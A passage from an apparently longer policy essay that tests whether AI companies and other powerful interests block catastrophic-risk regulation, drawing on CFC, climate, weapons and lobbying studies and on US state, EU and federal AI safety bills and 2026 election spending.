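Most interviewees worried that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. They described companies' attempts to narrow the EU's AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing power threshold above which a model counts as advanced. But most did not believe companies had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI. The counts record what a small group of experts thought important after seeing a prepared list, so they don't measure how often the methods succeed.

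*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, lists 27 mechanisms of regulatory capture and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate, and disputes over whether companies were breaking existing laws on matters such as privacy and copyright. The most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. The researchers say they did not measure how much capture occurs, and journalists are more likely to report a scandal than an ordinary meeting.

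In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical material in public comments. They extracted the evidence cited in 2,664 comments on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organisations cited more research and legal sources. They conclude that there is little support for the idea that companies can capture regulators through the information in public comments alone. Lobbyists could still have more influence in private meetings, which leave no such record.

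The best-known reply to fears of weak regulation is that large companies sometimes want rules. The economist George Stigler famously argued that established firms use strict regulation to keep out new competitors. Some of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought companies might support AI rules for similar reasons, for instance to turn their existing practices into law and make competitors bear the same costs. Others thought some companies sincerely care about public safety.

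The use of AI policy to weaken competitors came up in only three interviews, and one expert said that billion-dollar training runs already keep most newcomers out. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* also notes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers to entry in recent decades. This offers some reassurance to people who suspect that safety laws are a plot by the largest companies, but it also gives campaigners less reason to hope that those companies will be reliable allies. Wei and colleagues add that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

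### What would count as evidence

In its strong form, the objection is that powerful interests will block almost any serious near-term measure. A weaker form is that they will block or dilute measures that threaten their profits or military advantage and mostly ignore the rest. Supporting either form requires evidence of organised opposition from those who would lose. A failed bill isn't enough by itself, since Congress can refuse to fund pandemic preparation because voters don't ask for it, even when no company opposes the funding.

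If companies do too little about a risk because they would bear little of the loss, we would expect them to adopt cheap safeguards willingly and resist those that delay a valuable product. If Olson's mechanism is at work, we would expect popular laws to lose their most expensive provisions when the cost would fall on a few rich companies. We would also expect such laws to pass more easily when the affected industry is small, divided or able to sell a substitute.

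Racing and capture would lead companies to lobby differently. A company that cuts corners only because its rivals do would likely break its own promises when it falls behind, but welcome a strict limit that binds everyone. A company that wants to be left alone would likely try to weaken even that limit. Where capture succeeds, the laws that pass are likely to require little more than the largest companies already do, with generous exemptions or weak enforcement.

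The objection would look much weaker if a legislature imposed a costly limit on a rich industry that was united against it and enforced the limit for years, or if a leading company gave up large profits while its rivals did not. Governments may act against powerful interests after thousands of people have died, but that helps prevent an existential catastrophe only if a smaller disaster of the same kind happens first.

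## What happened with other dangers

Past dangers offer a rough test of whether powerful interests block protective measures. Nobody profited from some of these dangers, while governments could reduce others only by hurting a rich industry or giving up weapons. If the weaker form of the objection is right, protective measures should have gone furthest where few powerful people stood to lose from them.

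### Asteroids and mirror bacteria

No company profits from leaving a large asteroid undetected. In 1998 Congress ordered NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across by 2008. Asteroids of that size could cause a global catastrophe. Astronomers then knew of about 200, or some 20 per cent (Astronomy, 2025). The National Academies' *Defending Planet Earth* (2010) found that NASA had nearly met the target by 2009. By 2011 the share had reached 93 per cent (ECN, 2011). NASA now lists 874 asteroids of this size and estimates that about 50 remain to be found. None of those found is a current threat (Brucker, 2026).

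A second survey has gone much worse. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90 per cent of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres across by 2020 but authorised no extra money, as Astronomy's *We still can’t protect Earth from potentially hazardous asteroids* points out. These objects could destroy a city but not civilisation. By April 2025 NASA had found about 45 per cent, up from 24 per cent in September 2014, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025). At that pace it would reach 90 per cent in the late 2040s. A new space telescope should speed up the search, but funding constraints delayed its launch from 2026 to 2028 and raised its estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion.

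The asteroid search programme's budget was $41 million in 2025, and the office in charge had one full-time civil servant. Yet six in ten Americans say that watching for dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA. A popular measure can therefore fall decades behind schedule even if nobody lobbies against it.

Mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, would threaten far more people than a 140-metre asteroid, and preventing them would also require little sacrifice. Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) reported that the ability to create them was probably at least a decade away when 38 researchers warned against it in December 2024. A few scientists had the most to lose. Some had received a $3 million grant in 2019 to design and build mirror cells. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* describes how two former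 enthusiasts, Kate Adamala and Michael Kay, joined the call to stop.

After a meeting in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it to be safe. The organisers wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of no scientist who still had creating it as a long-term goal. But the statement is not binding, and The Debrief reports that experts who met in Paris that June agreed self-regulation would not be enough. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to make mirror life was growing, according to BBC Science Focus. The scientists changed course quickly, but they were giving up a distant prospect rather than a working product, and the agreement has not yet been tested by anyone both able and willing to build the organism.

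### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, air conditioners and aerosol sprays, were already a large business when scientists discovered the danger. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, which made nearly a quarter of the world's supply, had the most to lose.

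At first DuPont behaved as the objection predicts. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the company urged Congress to wait two or three years for better science and warned that CFC-related industries employed 200,000 Americans. It also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. When the Environmental Protection Agency proposed wider limits on CFCs in 1980, DuPont helped organise an industry group to resist them. It then stopped funding its research on substitutes, because customers wouldn't pay more for them while CFCs remained legal.

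Two things changed DuPont's interests. In the 1970s consumers turned against CFC aerosols and the US government restricted them, which left manufacturers with too many factories and poor profits. In 1985 British scientists discovered the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. An industry lobbyist and a DuPont manager concluded that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for international limits.

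By then a ban looked like a commercial opportunity. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and few rivals had the expertise to make them. Refrigerator manufacturers had little reason to object, since the chemicals were a small part of their costs. The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, required countries to halve production by about the end of the century. In March 1988 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs, three weeks after its chairman had said the evidence didn't call for dramatic cuts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*. In 1990, sixteen years after Molina and Rowland's paper, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely.

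DuPont's executives said they had followed the science, and a scientific panel had just reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had made the important decision in 1986, for commercial reasons. Either way, the threat of regulation helped create the business case for more regulation. DuPont didn't get everything it wanted, because Congress later taxed its windfall profits and restricted some of the substitutes, but small producers, especially in developing countries, lost more.

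The Montreal Protocol has had lasting results. Every UN member state has ratified it, production of the main CFCs has almost ended, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by about 2040. In 2018 researchers detected unexpected emissions of one banned CFC. Other researchers traced them largely to eastern China, and the emissions fell again within a few years.

### Climate legislation and the fossil fuel industry

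Maxwell and Briscoe doubted that climate policy would go as smoothly, because the costs would fall on a few industries and the benefits would be spread widely. Oil and coal companies had no replacement product that would earn them more than their existing business if carbon emissions were limited.

The United States came closest to such a limit with the Waxman-Markey bill. It would have cut emissions to 17 per cent below their 2005 level by 2020, using permits that companies could trade. The House of Representatives passed it in 2009, but Senate leaders abandoned it the next year. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying over the bill, about 14 per cent of all US spending on lobbying at the time.

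The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated in 2019 how much difference this made. They first had to work out which companies expected to gain or lose, since public statements can mislead. They used a betting market on whether the bill would pass, as Meng explains in *Political lobbying and climate policy*. If a company's share price tended to fall when the odds of passage rose, investors expected the bill to hurt it. Gabbatiss (2019), in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*, lists Marathon Oil, Ford and Walmart among the likely losers and General Electric among the likely winners.

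Companies that stood to gain from the Waxman–Markey bill spent more on lobbying in total, but lobbying by those that stood to lose was more effective. EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value* reports that, in a model of how companies compete for influence, the bill had a 55 per cent chance of passing without lobbying and 42 per cent with it. An earlier study had put the bill's worldwide benefit at $467 billion, so the 13-point drop in its chance of passing had an expected cost to the world of about $60 billion. Meng separately estimated that the bill would have reduced the value of US listed companies by $150 billion. They spent less than half a cent on lobbying for every dollar of that loss.

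These numbers come from one bill and depend on the model, but they don't support the strongest version of the objection. Lobbying cut the bill's chance of passing by about a quarter. Even without lobbying, the bill would have been only slightly more likely to pass than to fail. Meng mentions other obstacles, including the death of Senator Ted Kennedy, which ended the Democrats' filibuster-proof majority, and President Obama's decision to put health care first.

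Meng and Rode suggest giving more free permits to the companies that would otherwise lose, so that they have less reason to fight. Europe did something similar. Its carbon market has capped emissions from power stations and heavy industry since 2005, and governments initially gave away most of the permits. By 2024 those emissions had fallen to about half their 2005 level, partly for other reasons such as cheaper renewable energy. This costly limit on rich industries has lasted two decades, although the industries were never completely united against it.

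The United States tried subsidies instead. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered large tax credits for clean energy and imposed no national cap on carbon dioxide. The credits won support that helped pass the law, but in 2025 a new Congress ended many of them early, even though the companies receiving the credits had reason to defend them.

### Nuclear and biological weapons

With nuclear weapons, the powerful interests are the governments themselves. The number of warheads worldwide peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 12,200 in January 2025, of which roughly 9,600 were in military stockpiles and most of the others awaited dismantling. Much of this decline of more than 80 per cent came in the 1990s, after the end of the Cold War had made many of the weapons redundant.

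Although weapons laboratories and military contractors stood to lose work, the United States and Russia scrapped thousands of warheads because they could still deter each other with the rest. They have refused to go much further. South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. The treaty banning nuclear weapons came into force in 2021 with no nuclear-armed members.

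The reductions have so far outlasted many of the agreements behind them. In 2019 the United States left the treaty banning ground-based intermediate-range missiles, accusing Russia of breaking it. New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. China, which New START never covered, had about 600 warheads in 2025 and was adding more. The remaining weapons could still kill billions of people, so the risk of catastrophe has probably fallen less than the number of warheads has.

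Efforts to ban biological weapons seem at first to have been more successful. President Nixon renounced them in 1969, partly because the United States already had nuclear weapons and didn't want a cheap alternative to spread. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans their development and possession, opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Nearly every country has now joined.

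The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention at the start and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, much of it under a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

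The convention had no inspectors who might have caught this. Negotiators spent years on a system of inspections, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, saying it wouldn't catch cheats and would put national security and companies' confidential information at risk. The convention therefore still has no routine inspections. It failed politically, since one of the most important countries broke it throughout its first seventeen years in force. But it probably helped make biological weapons disreputable, since no government now openly claims to have them.

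### How often organised interests get their way

A few famous cases can't show how often money decides policy, so Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007), in *Does Money Buy Power*, studied 98 issues chosen at random from those on which people were lobbying the US government. They used more than 300 interviews and records on over 1,200 organisations. Businesses had much more money than citizens' groups, but richer organisations were no more likely to be on the winning side. One reason was that rich and poor groups often worked together, so the money on each side of an issue tended to balance.

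For example, banks repeatedly failed to stop credit unions from expanding, because the public liked credit unions and a federal agency supported them. Another campaign tried to abolish a 3 per cent tax on telephone bills. Nearly 100 groups backed the repeal, it had no organised opponents, and only two members of the House voted against it. But the Senate did not act on it before the session ended, and by the next session the budget surplus that would have paid for it had gone.

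The team's book, *Lobbying and Policy Change*, reports that 60 per cent of the campaigns failed to change policy, that resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between success and failure, and that the existing policy had a huge advantage. Waxman-Markey fits this pattern, since those likely to gain from the bill spent more and it still failed. A company can therefore benefit from the political system without outspending anyone. If the law currently lets it do something dangerous, its opponents have to get a bill through Congress, and the company can keep the law as it is by blocking that bill at any one stage.

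The best-known evidence that business does have unusual influence is Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics*. They studied 1,779 policy changes that pollsters asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002, and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. They then compared the influence of the views of people with average incomes, the views of people richer than 90 per cent of the population, and the positions of powerful interest groups. The table shows how the estimated chance of adoption changes with each when the other two are neutral.

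| Whose position changes | Chance of adoption if mostly opposed | Chance if mostly in favour |
|---|---|---|
| People with average incomes | about 30% | about 30% |
| Affluent people | 18% | 45% |
| Interest groups | 16% | 47% |

Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence. Business groups had almost twice the influence of mass membership groups, mainly because more of them took part in each dispute.

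Critics have focused on the comparison between rich and average citizens, whose views are so similar that it is hard to separate their influence statistically. Bashir (2015) tested the method on simulated data in which average citizens had about half as much influence as the rich. In more than a fifth of the trials, the method wrongly estimated average citizens' influence at practically zero. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win*, found that majorities of the two groups agreed on 89.6 per cent of the policies. They disagreed on only 185, and the rich got their way on 98 of those, or 53 per cent.

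These criticisms weaken the estimate for interest groups much less, because those groups' positions had almost no correlation with the views of either income group. That estimate is also more relevant to AI companies. But even when five powerful groups strongly opposed a change and none supported it, the estimated chance of adoption was 16 per cent. The whole model explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes, so it leaves out most of what determines whether a policy passes.

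The two projects' findings conflict less than they seem to, because Gilens and Page counted which powerful groups were on each side, whereas Baumgartner's team measured resources such as budgets and lobbyists. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests that the positions of a few established groups can matter even when the two sides' total spending cancels out. Neither project provides much evidence about measures that could destroy an industry's main product, since most of the issues they covered were more ordinary.

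### Technologies that people held back from

Studies of lobbying also leave out technologies that people could have developed but mostly didn't. Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, collected examples in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) to challenge the idea that nobody ever gives up a valuable technology. They include human cloning, genetic modification of humans, geoengineering and some kinds of medical research. In 1974, for instance, biologists paused certain experiments on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) until they had agreed on safety rules.

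Scientists in many countries have held back from editing the genes of embryos, even though no worldwide treaty requires this and a country might gain an economic advantage from healthier or more capable citizens. When the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, collected similar cases in *Paths Untaken* (2022). He argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they notice the technologies around them and forget those that were never finished. Sweden, for example, worked towards a nuclear weapon for years and then stopped. More countries have explored or begun nuclear weapons programmes and then abandoned them than have nuclear weapons today.

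Such lists refute the claim that any useful technology will inevitably be built, but they don't show that restraint is easy. Some of the technologies listed may have been less attractive than they look. Grace allows that chemical and biological weapons might not be very useful, and Sweden could rely partly on other countries for protection. Restraint can also be a mistake. Grace mentions that US regulators prevented human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus for decades, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year.

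### Why AI may be harder

People remember the Montreal Protocol because it worked, and Waxman-Markey because it nearly became law. Neither these cases nor the lists by Grace and Maas are a random sample, so we can't use their success rate as the chance that the next measure will succeed. The 98 lobbying issues were a random sample, but hardly any resembled a limit on a technology that might kill everyone.

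Industries fight hardest against the measures that would cost them most, and those measures often cost the public a lot too. A cap on carbon emissions reduces oil companies' profits and raises drivers' fuel bills, so it might have trouble passing Congress even if oil companies didn't oppose it. Organisations may also choose fights they expect to win, which would make them look more powerful than they are. The pattern across the cases fits the weaker form of the objection, but it would also appear if expensive measures were simply unpopular.

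The size of the potential gains is probably the most important difference. DuPont sold about $600 million of CFCs a year but could offer its customers substitutes, and mirror bacteria had no customers. Advanced AI might be useful in almost every industry and to every army, and a company that stopped developing it would have no obvious substitute to sell. For governments, the closest comparison is nuclear weapons. The countries that depended most on them agreed to reduce their arsenals but never to give them up. A partial limit on AI might likewise be achievable, but it would help much less if a single system built within the limit could cause an existential catastrophe.

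## Attempts to pass AI safety laws

Since 2024, American legislators have proposed several laws to prevent AI catastrophes. These bills are a more direct test of the objection about powerful interests than CFCs or carbon permits, because the bills would restrict frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models and include some of the world's richest firms.

### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

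State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, developers would have had to protect it against cyberattacks and make sure they could shut the whole system down. The bill would also have prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

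OpenAI, Google, Meta and many technology investors opposed the bill. After Wiener accepted several amendments, Anthropic, another frontier AI company, said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In his veto message, reprinted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he objected that the bill covered only the largest models when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. Newsom agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and asked a group of experts for advice.

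Wiener's second bill, SB 53, drew on the experts' report, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those training models with over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in costs | Those training models with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only if revenue exceeds $500 million a year |
| Before training | Cybersecurity, a full shutdown capability and reasonable measures against critical harm | No required safeguards; large developers publish a framework describing their own |
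| Before release | Test for critical harm and add safeguards; no release if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a report; large developers include a summary of their risk assessments |
| Independent audits | Required | Not required |
| Regulator | A new board to issue rules on which models are covered and set audit standards | No new regulator; a state department recommends changes to the definitions |
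| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Data centres | Check whether customers intend to train a covered model | No duty |
| Whistleblowers | Protection for employees | Protection only for employees who handle the risk of serious incidents |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
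| Public computing cluster for research | Planned | Planned, if the state funds it |

The most important loss was the power to stop a dangerous model. Under SB 1047, the state's attorney general could have asked a court to block one. Under SB 53, a company may release any model it likes if it publishes the right documents and follows its own framework. The fines also shrank enormously. A developer that spent $1 billion on computing for one model could have faced a $100 million fine for a first offence under SB 1047, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. (The two fines punish different conduct. SB 1047's applied when a model caused harm or posed an imminent danger, whereas a company can break SB 53 by failing to file a report.)

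Legislators weakened some parts of SB 53 late in the process. The successive drafts in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that the bill once required annual independent audits starting in 2030. The Assembly committee lists the audit requirement among the provisions that legislators removed or weakened to satisfy opponents. Legislators also lowered the $10 million maximum fine, raised the $100 million revenue threshold and removed whistleblower protection for contractors. Companies no longer had to publish their assessments of models they use only internally, and could instead send confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

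Even then, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations said they would oppose it unless it was changed further. They wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before being penalized, and called a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

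The changes from SB 1047 to SB 53 fit Olson's prediction better than they fit Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047. Legislators kept the popular general aim and dropped the provisions that would have cost a few companies most. SB 53 does little more than SB 1047 about small but dangerous models, because it has the same computing threshold and places most of its duties on companies with large revenues. The bill didn't lack support, since the Senate had passed an earlier version of SB 53 by 37 votes to none.

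SB 53 also fits the prediction that laws will require little more than the largest companies already do. Anthropic said it supported the bill partly because it would legally require practices that Anthropic and many of its competitors already follow. But the company also argued that without such a law, competition might lead developers to abandon those practices. According to the final text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an archive of AI laws, the state can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework. The developer may rewrite the framework whenever it wants, even to withdraw a commitment, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

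### New York and Illinois

In June 2025 the New York legislature passed the RAISE Act, a similar bill co-written by Assemblymember Alex Bores. It gave companies 72 hours to report a serious incident and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. New York governors can ask for amendments before they sign a bill (MultiState, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating the maximum fines down to $1 million and $3 million.

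*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York also removed a requirement for independent audits, after months of negotiations that the industry heavily influenced. Accounts differ on what audit requirements remained. The Springfield Business Journal describes a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to cover it. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Latham & Watkins, finds no equivalent of annual audits in New York's law.

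Illinois then adopted the audit requirement that California had dropped. Under SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, companies with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. TechNet, one of the associations that had asked California for changes, objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments because no national standards exist. But OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill. The Illinois House passed it unanimously, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

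The industry's success in California therefore lasted less than a year. Companies that want to keep a rule out of American law have to defeat it in every large state, and losing in one state can affect what they do everywhere if they find it easier to follow one set of practices nationwide. Crowell & Moring think the three state laws already amount to a national framework. The industry's divisions also mattered in Illinois. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, but two years later it supported the Illinois law, which included annual audits that a trade association resisted.

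However, the Illinois auditors will check only whether a company has followed its own framework. If the framework allows a company to release a model that might help terrorists build a biological weapon, an auditor could truthfully report full compliance. SB 1047 would have held the model itself to an external standard, and no state has yet passed a law that does so.

### The European Union's AI Act

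The European Union (EU) has gone further on paper. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Regulators can also consider other evidence, such as a model's test results or number of users. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

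Most of the pressure for delay concerned a different part of the law, which covers "high-risk" uses of AI in areas such as hiring and credit. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the main obligations. The European Commission refused at first, but in November it proposed simplifying the Act and postponing the high-risk rules, due in August 2026, until as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

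The proposal didn't postpone the duties on the most capable models, which had applied since August 2025 and which the Act let the Commission enforce with fines from August 2026. The delay is good evidence that companies can slow a law after losing the vote on it, but it would mostly affect protections against AI's everyday harms. Weak enforcement of the systemic-risk rules would matter more to campaigners who care about existential risk, because those rules leave a company considerable freedom to decide how to assess and reduce its own risks.

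### Attempts to override state laws

American companies often argue that they can't comply with fifty different sets of rules. Congress can solve this by overriding state laws with a federal law, which is called preemption. Safety campaigners might accept preemption if the federal law were strong, but the first major proposal would have overridden state laws without setting comparable safety rules.

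In 2025 Republicans in the House of Representatives added a ten-year ban on state AI laws to President Trump's main tax and spending bill. The House passed the bill with the ban in it, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The White House then tried and failed to add it to a defence bill, according to *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026), an article by a Democratic congresswoman who has written her own AI bill.

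The Senate vote was a serious defeat for the companies and investors who wanted the ban, but it makes opposition to the ban look stronger than it was. Senator Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Many opponents cared mainly about states' power, or about laws on children's safety and faked images that the ban would also have blocked. The vote showed that senators wouldn't prevent states from regulating AI in general, which is a much weaker commitment than supporting strict rules on catastrophic risk.

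On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It told the White House's science office to recommend federal legislation that would override conflicting state laws (Mitchell, 2026, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*). Trahan says it also directed the Justice Department to act against states that had passed protections. A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. But state legislators who expect an expensive lawsuit may hesitate to pass another law.

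### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft federal law that would have set national safety rules for companies and, in return, stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that industry, civil society and labour groups also opposed it. The White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

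In July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced the part on catastrophic risk as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three levels of duties, each adding to the one before.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trains a model with over 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
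| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum standards; have an annual audit |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in the past 36 months | Hire a licensed organisation to judge continuously whether safeguards are adequate |

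The bill would restore much of what California gave up. A company that broke the ordinary rules could face a fine of $1 million a day for each violation. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its release, its use inside the company or even its development. A first order would last up to 45 days. A final order could last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it after making a new finding. Anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to ten years.

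The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines safeguards as adequate when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a company expects its model to bring $1 trillion in benefits, with a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe that costs $50 trillion. The expected loss is $500 billion, so the model would pass. A longtermist who counted the loss of future generations would reject it, and many citizens with no share in the benefits might too.

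Officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so the bill might not cover equally dangerous models if developers learned to build them with less computing power. The bill would also forbid every other federal official, including the president, from restricting a model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through these emergency orders. Protection would therefore depend on whether the Secretary of Commerce, whom the president chooses, was willing to halt a valuable product before it caused a disaster.

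In exchange, states would lose the power to set their own rules on how developers disclose catastrophic risks, submit to audits and report incidents. The summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. This preemption covers fewer subjects than the June draft did, but it has no expiry date.

Giving up new state rules in exchange for the FRONTIER Act as now written could improve safety, because none of the three state laws includes an outside judgment of whether safeguards are adequate or a power to halt a model. But Illinois could adopt audits after California rejected them only because both states were free to legislate. If Congress passed the Act, opponents of strict regulation would have to win only at the federal level, and states couldn't respond with new rules of the same kind if a later administration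 neglected to enforce it.

The sponsors wanted a bill that Republicans could accept. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Obernolte promised to protect the public "without undermining American innovation", and another sponsor called the bill imperfect but able to become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and lists no further progress by early September. On 1 December Trahan was still revising it. Congress has therefore produced a detailed proposal but no law, and any bill it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

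### Money in the 2026 elections

Companies and investors also tried to influence who would be elected to write the next bills. They spent mainly through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wanted light regulation and a federal law that would override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a large investment firm, gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, a founder and the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The rival network, Public First, wanted stronger safeguards. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers gave to Public First's super PACs.

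Sledge (2026) points out in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic said its gifts to the nonprofit couldn't be spent on elections. It would therefore be wrong to count the whole $40 million as campaign money. The gift could still have helped the network's campaigns indirectly, by paying for other work and freeing other donors' money for campaigns.

The two main trackers give different totals, possibly because they count different committees. Transformer, an AI policy publication, put spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million as of 6 November 2026. Leading the Future's side spent $27.9 million of this. The other $44.4 million came from Public First, its allies and some populist groups that wanted to make the AI industry's money a political liability. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported on 5 November that Tech Influence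 Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White, gave a total of $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

According to Transformer's figures, the groups that favoured stronger rules outspent Leading the Future's side by about 1.6 to 1, so the elections didn't test whether safety campaigners would win against an industry with more money. These groups also relied heavily on people whose fortunes came from AI. If Anthropic and its staff decided that a particular safety law went too far, campaigners could lose much of their funding to campaign for it.

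The industry's spending may have helped create its own opposition. In *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026), the investor Jacob Eliosoff says he started giving after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising. He feared that politicians would be too frightened to criticise AI, as he thought many had been with cryptocurrency in 2024. Brockman later dropped plans to give a second $25 million, partly because OpenAI employees objected. Both cases fit Leech and colleagues' finding that the money on the two sides of an issue tends to balance.

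### The race against Alex Bores

The most expensive fight was over Bores's candidacy in the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge counts $21.3 million for both networks together, slightly less than the sum of Stan's figures. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

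Leading the Future achieved its immediate aim of keeping Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, out of Congress. Yet the district still nominated someone who said he wanted to make AI safer, and Bores had received nearly twice as much outside help as his opponents had spent attacking him. Nobody knows how he would have done without the outside spending on both sides. The race may have frightened other politicians, since few could count on $15 million of support if the industry attacked them. Or they may have concluded that AI safety was popular, since the winner supported it too.

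The networks became much more cautious afterwards. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future put most of its general election money into safe seats, whose winners would probably have won anyway. Such spending can still gain a legislator's goodwill, but it makes the network's overall record of wins nearly meaningless as a measure of its power.

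### The general election

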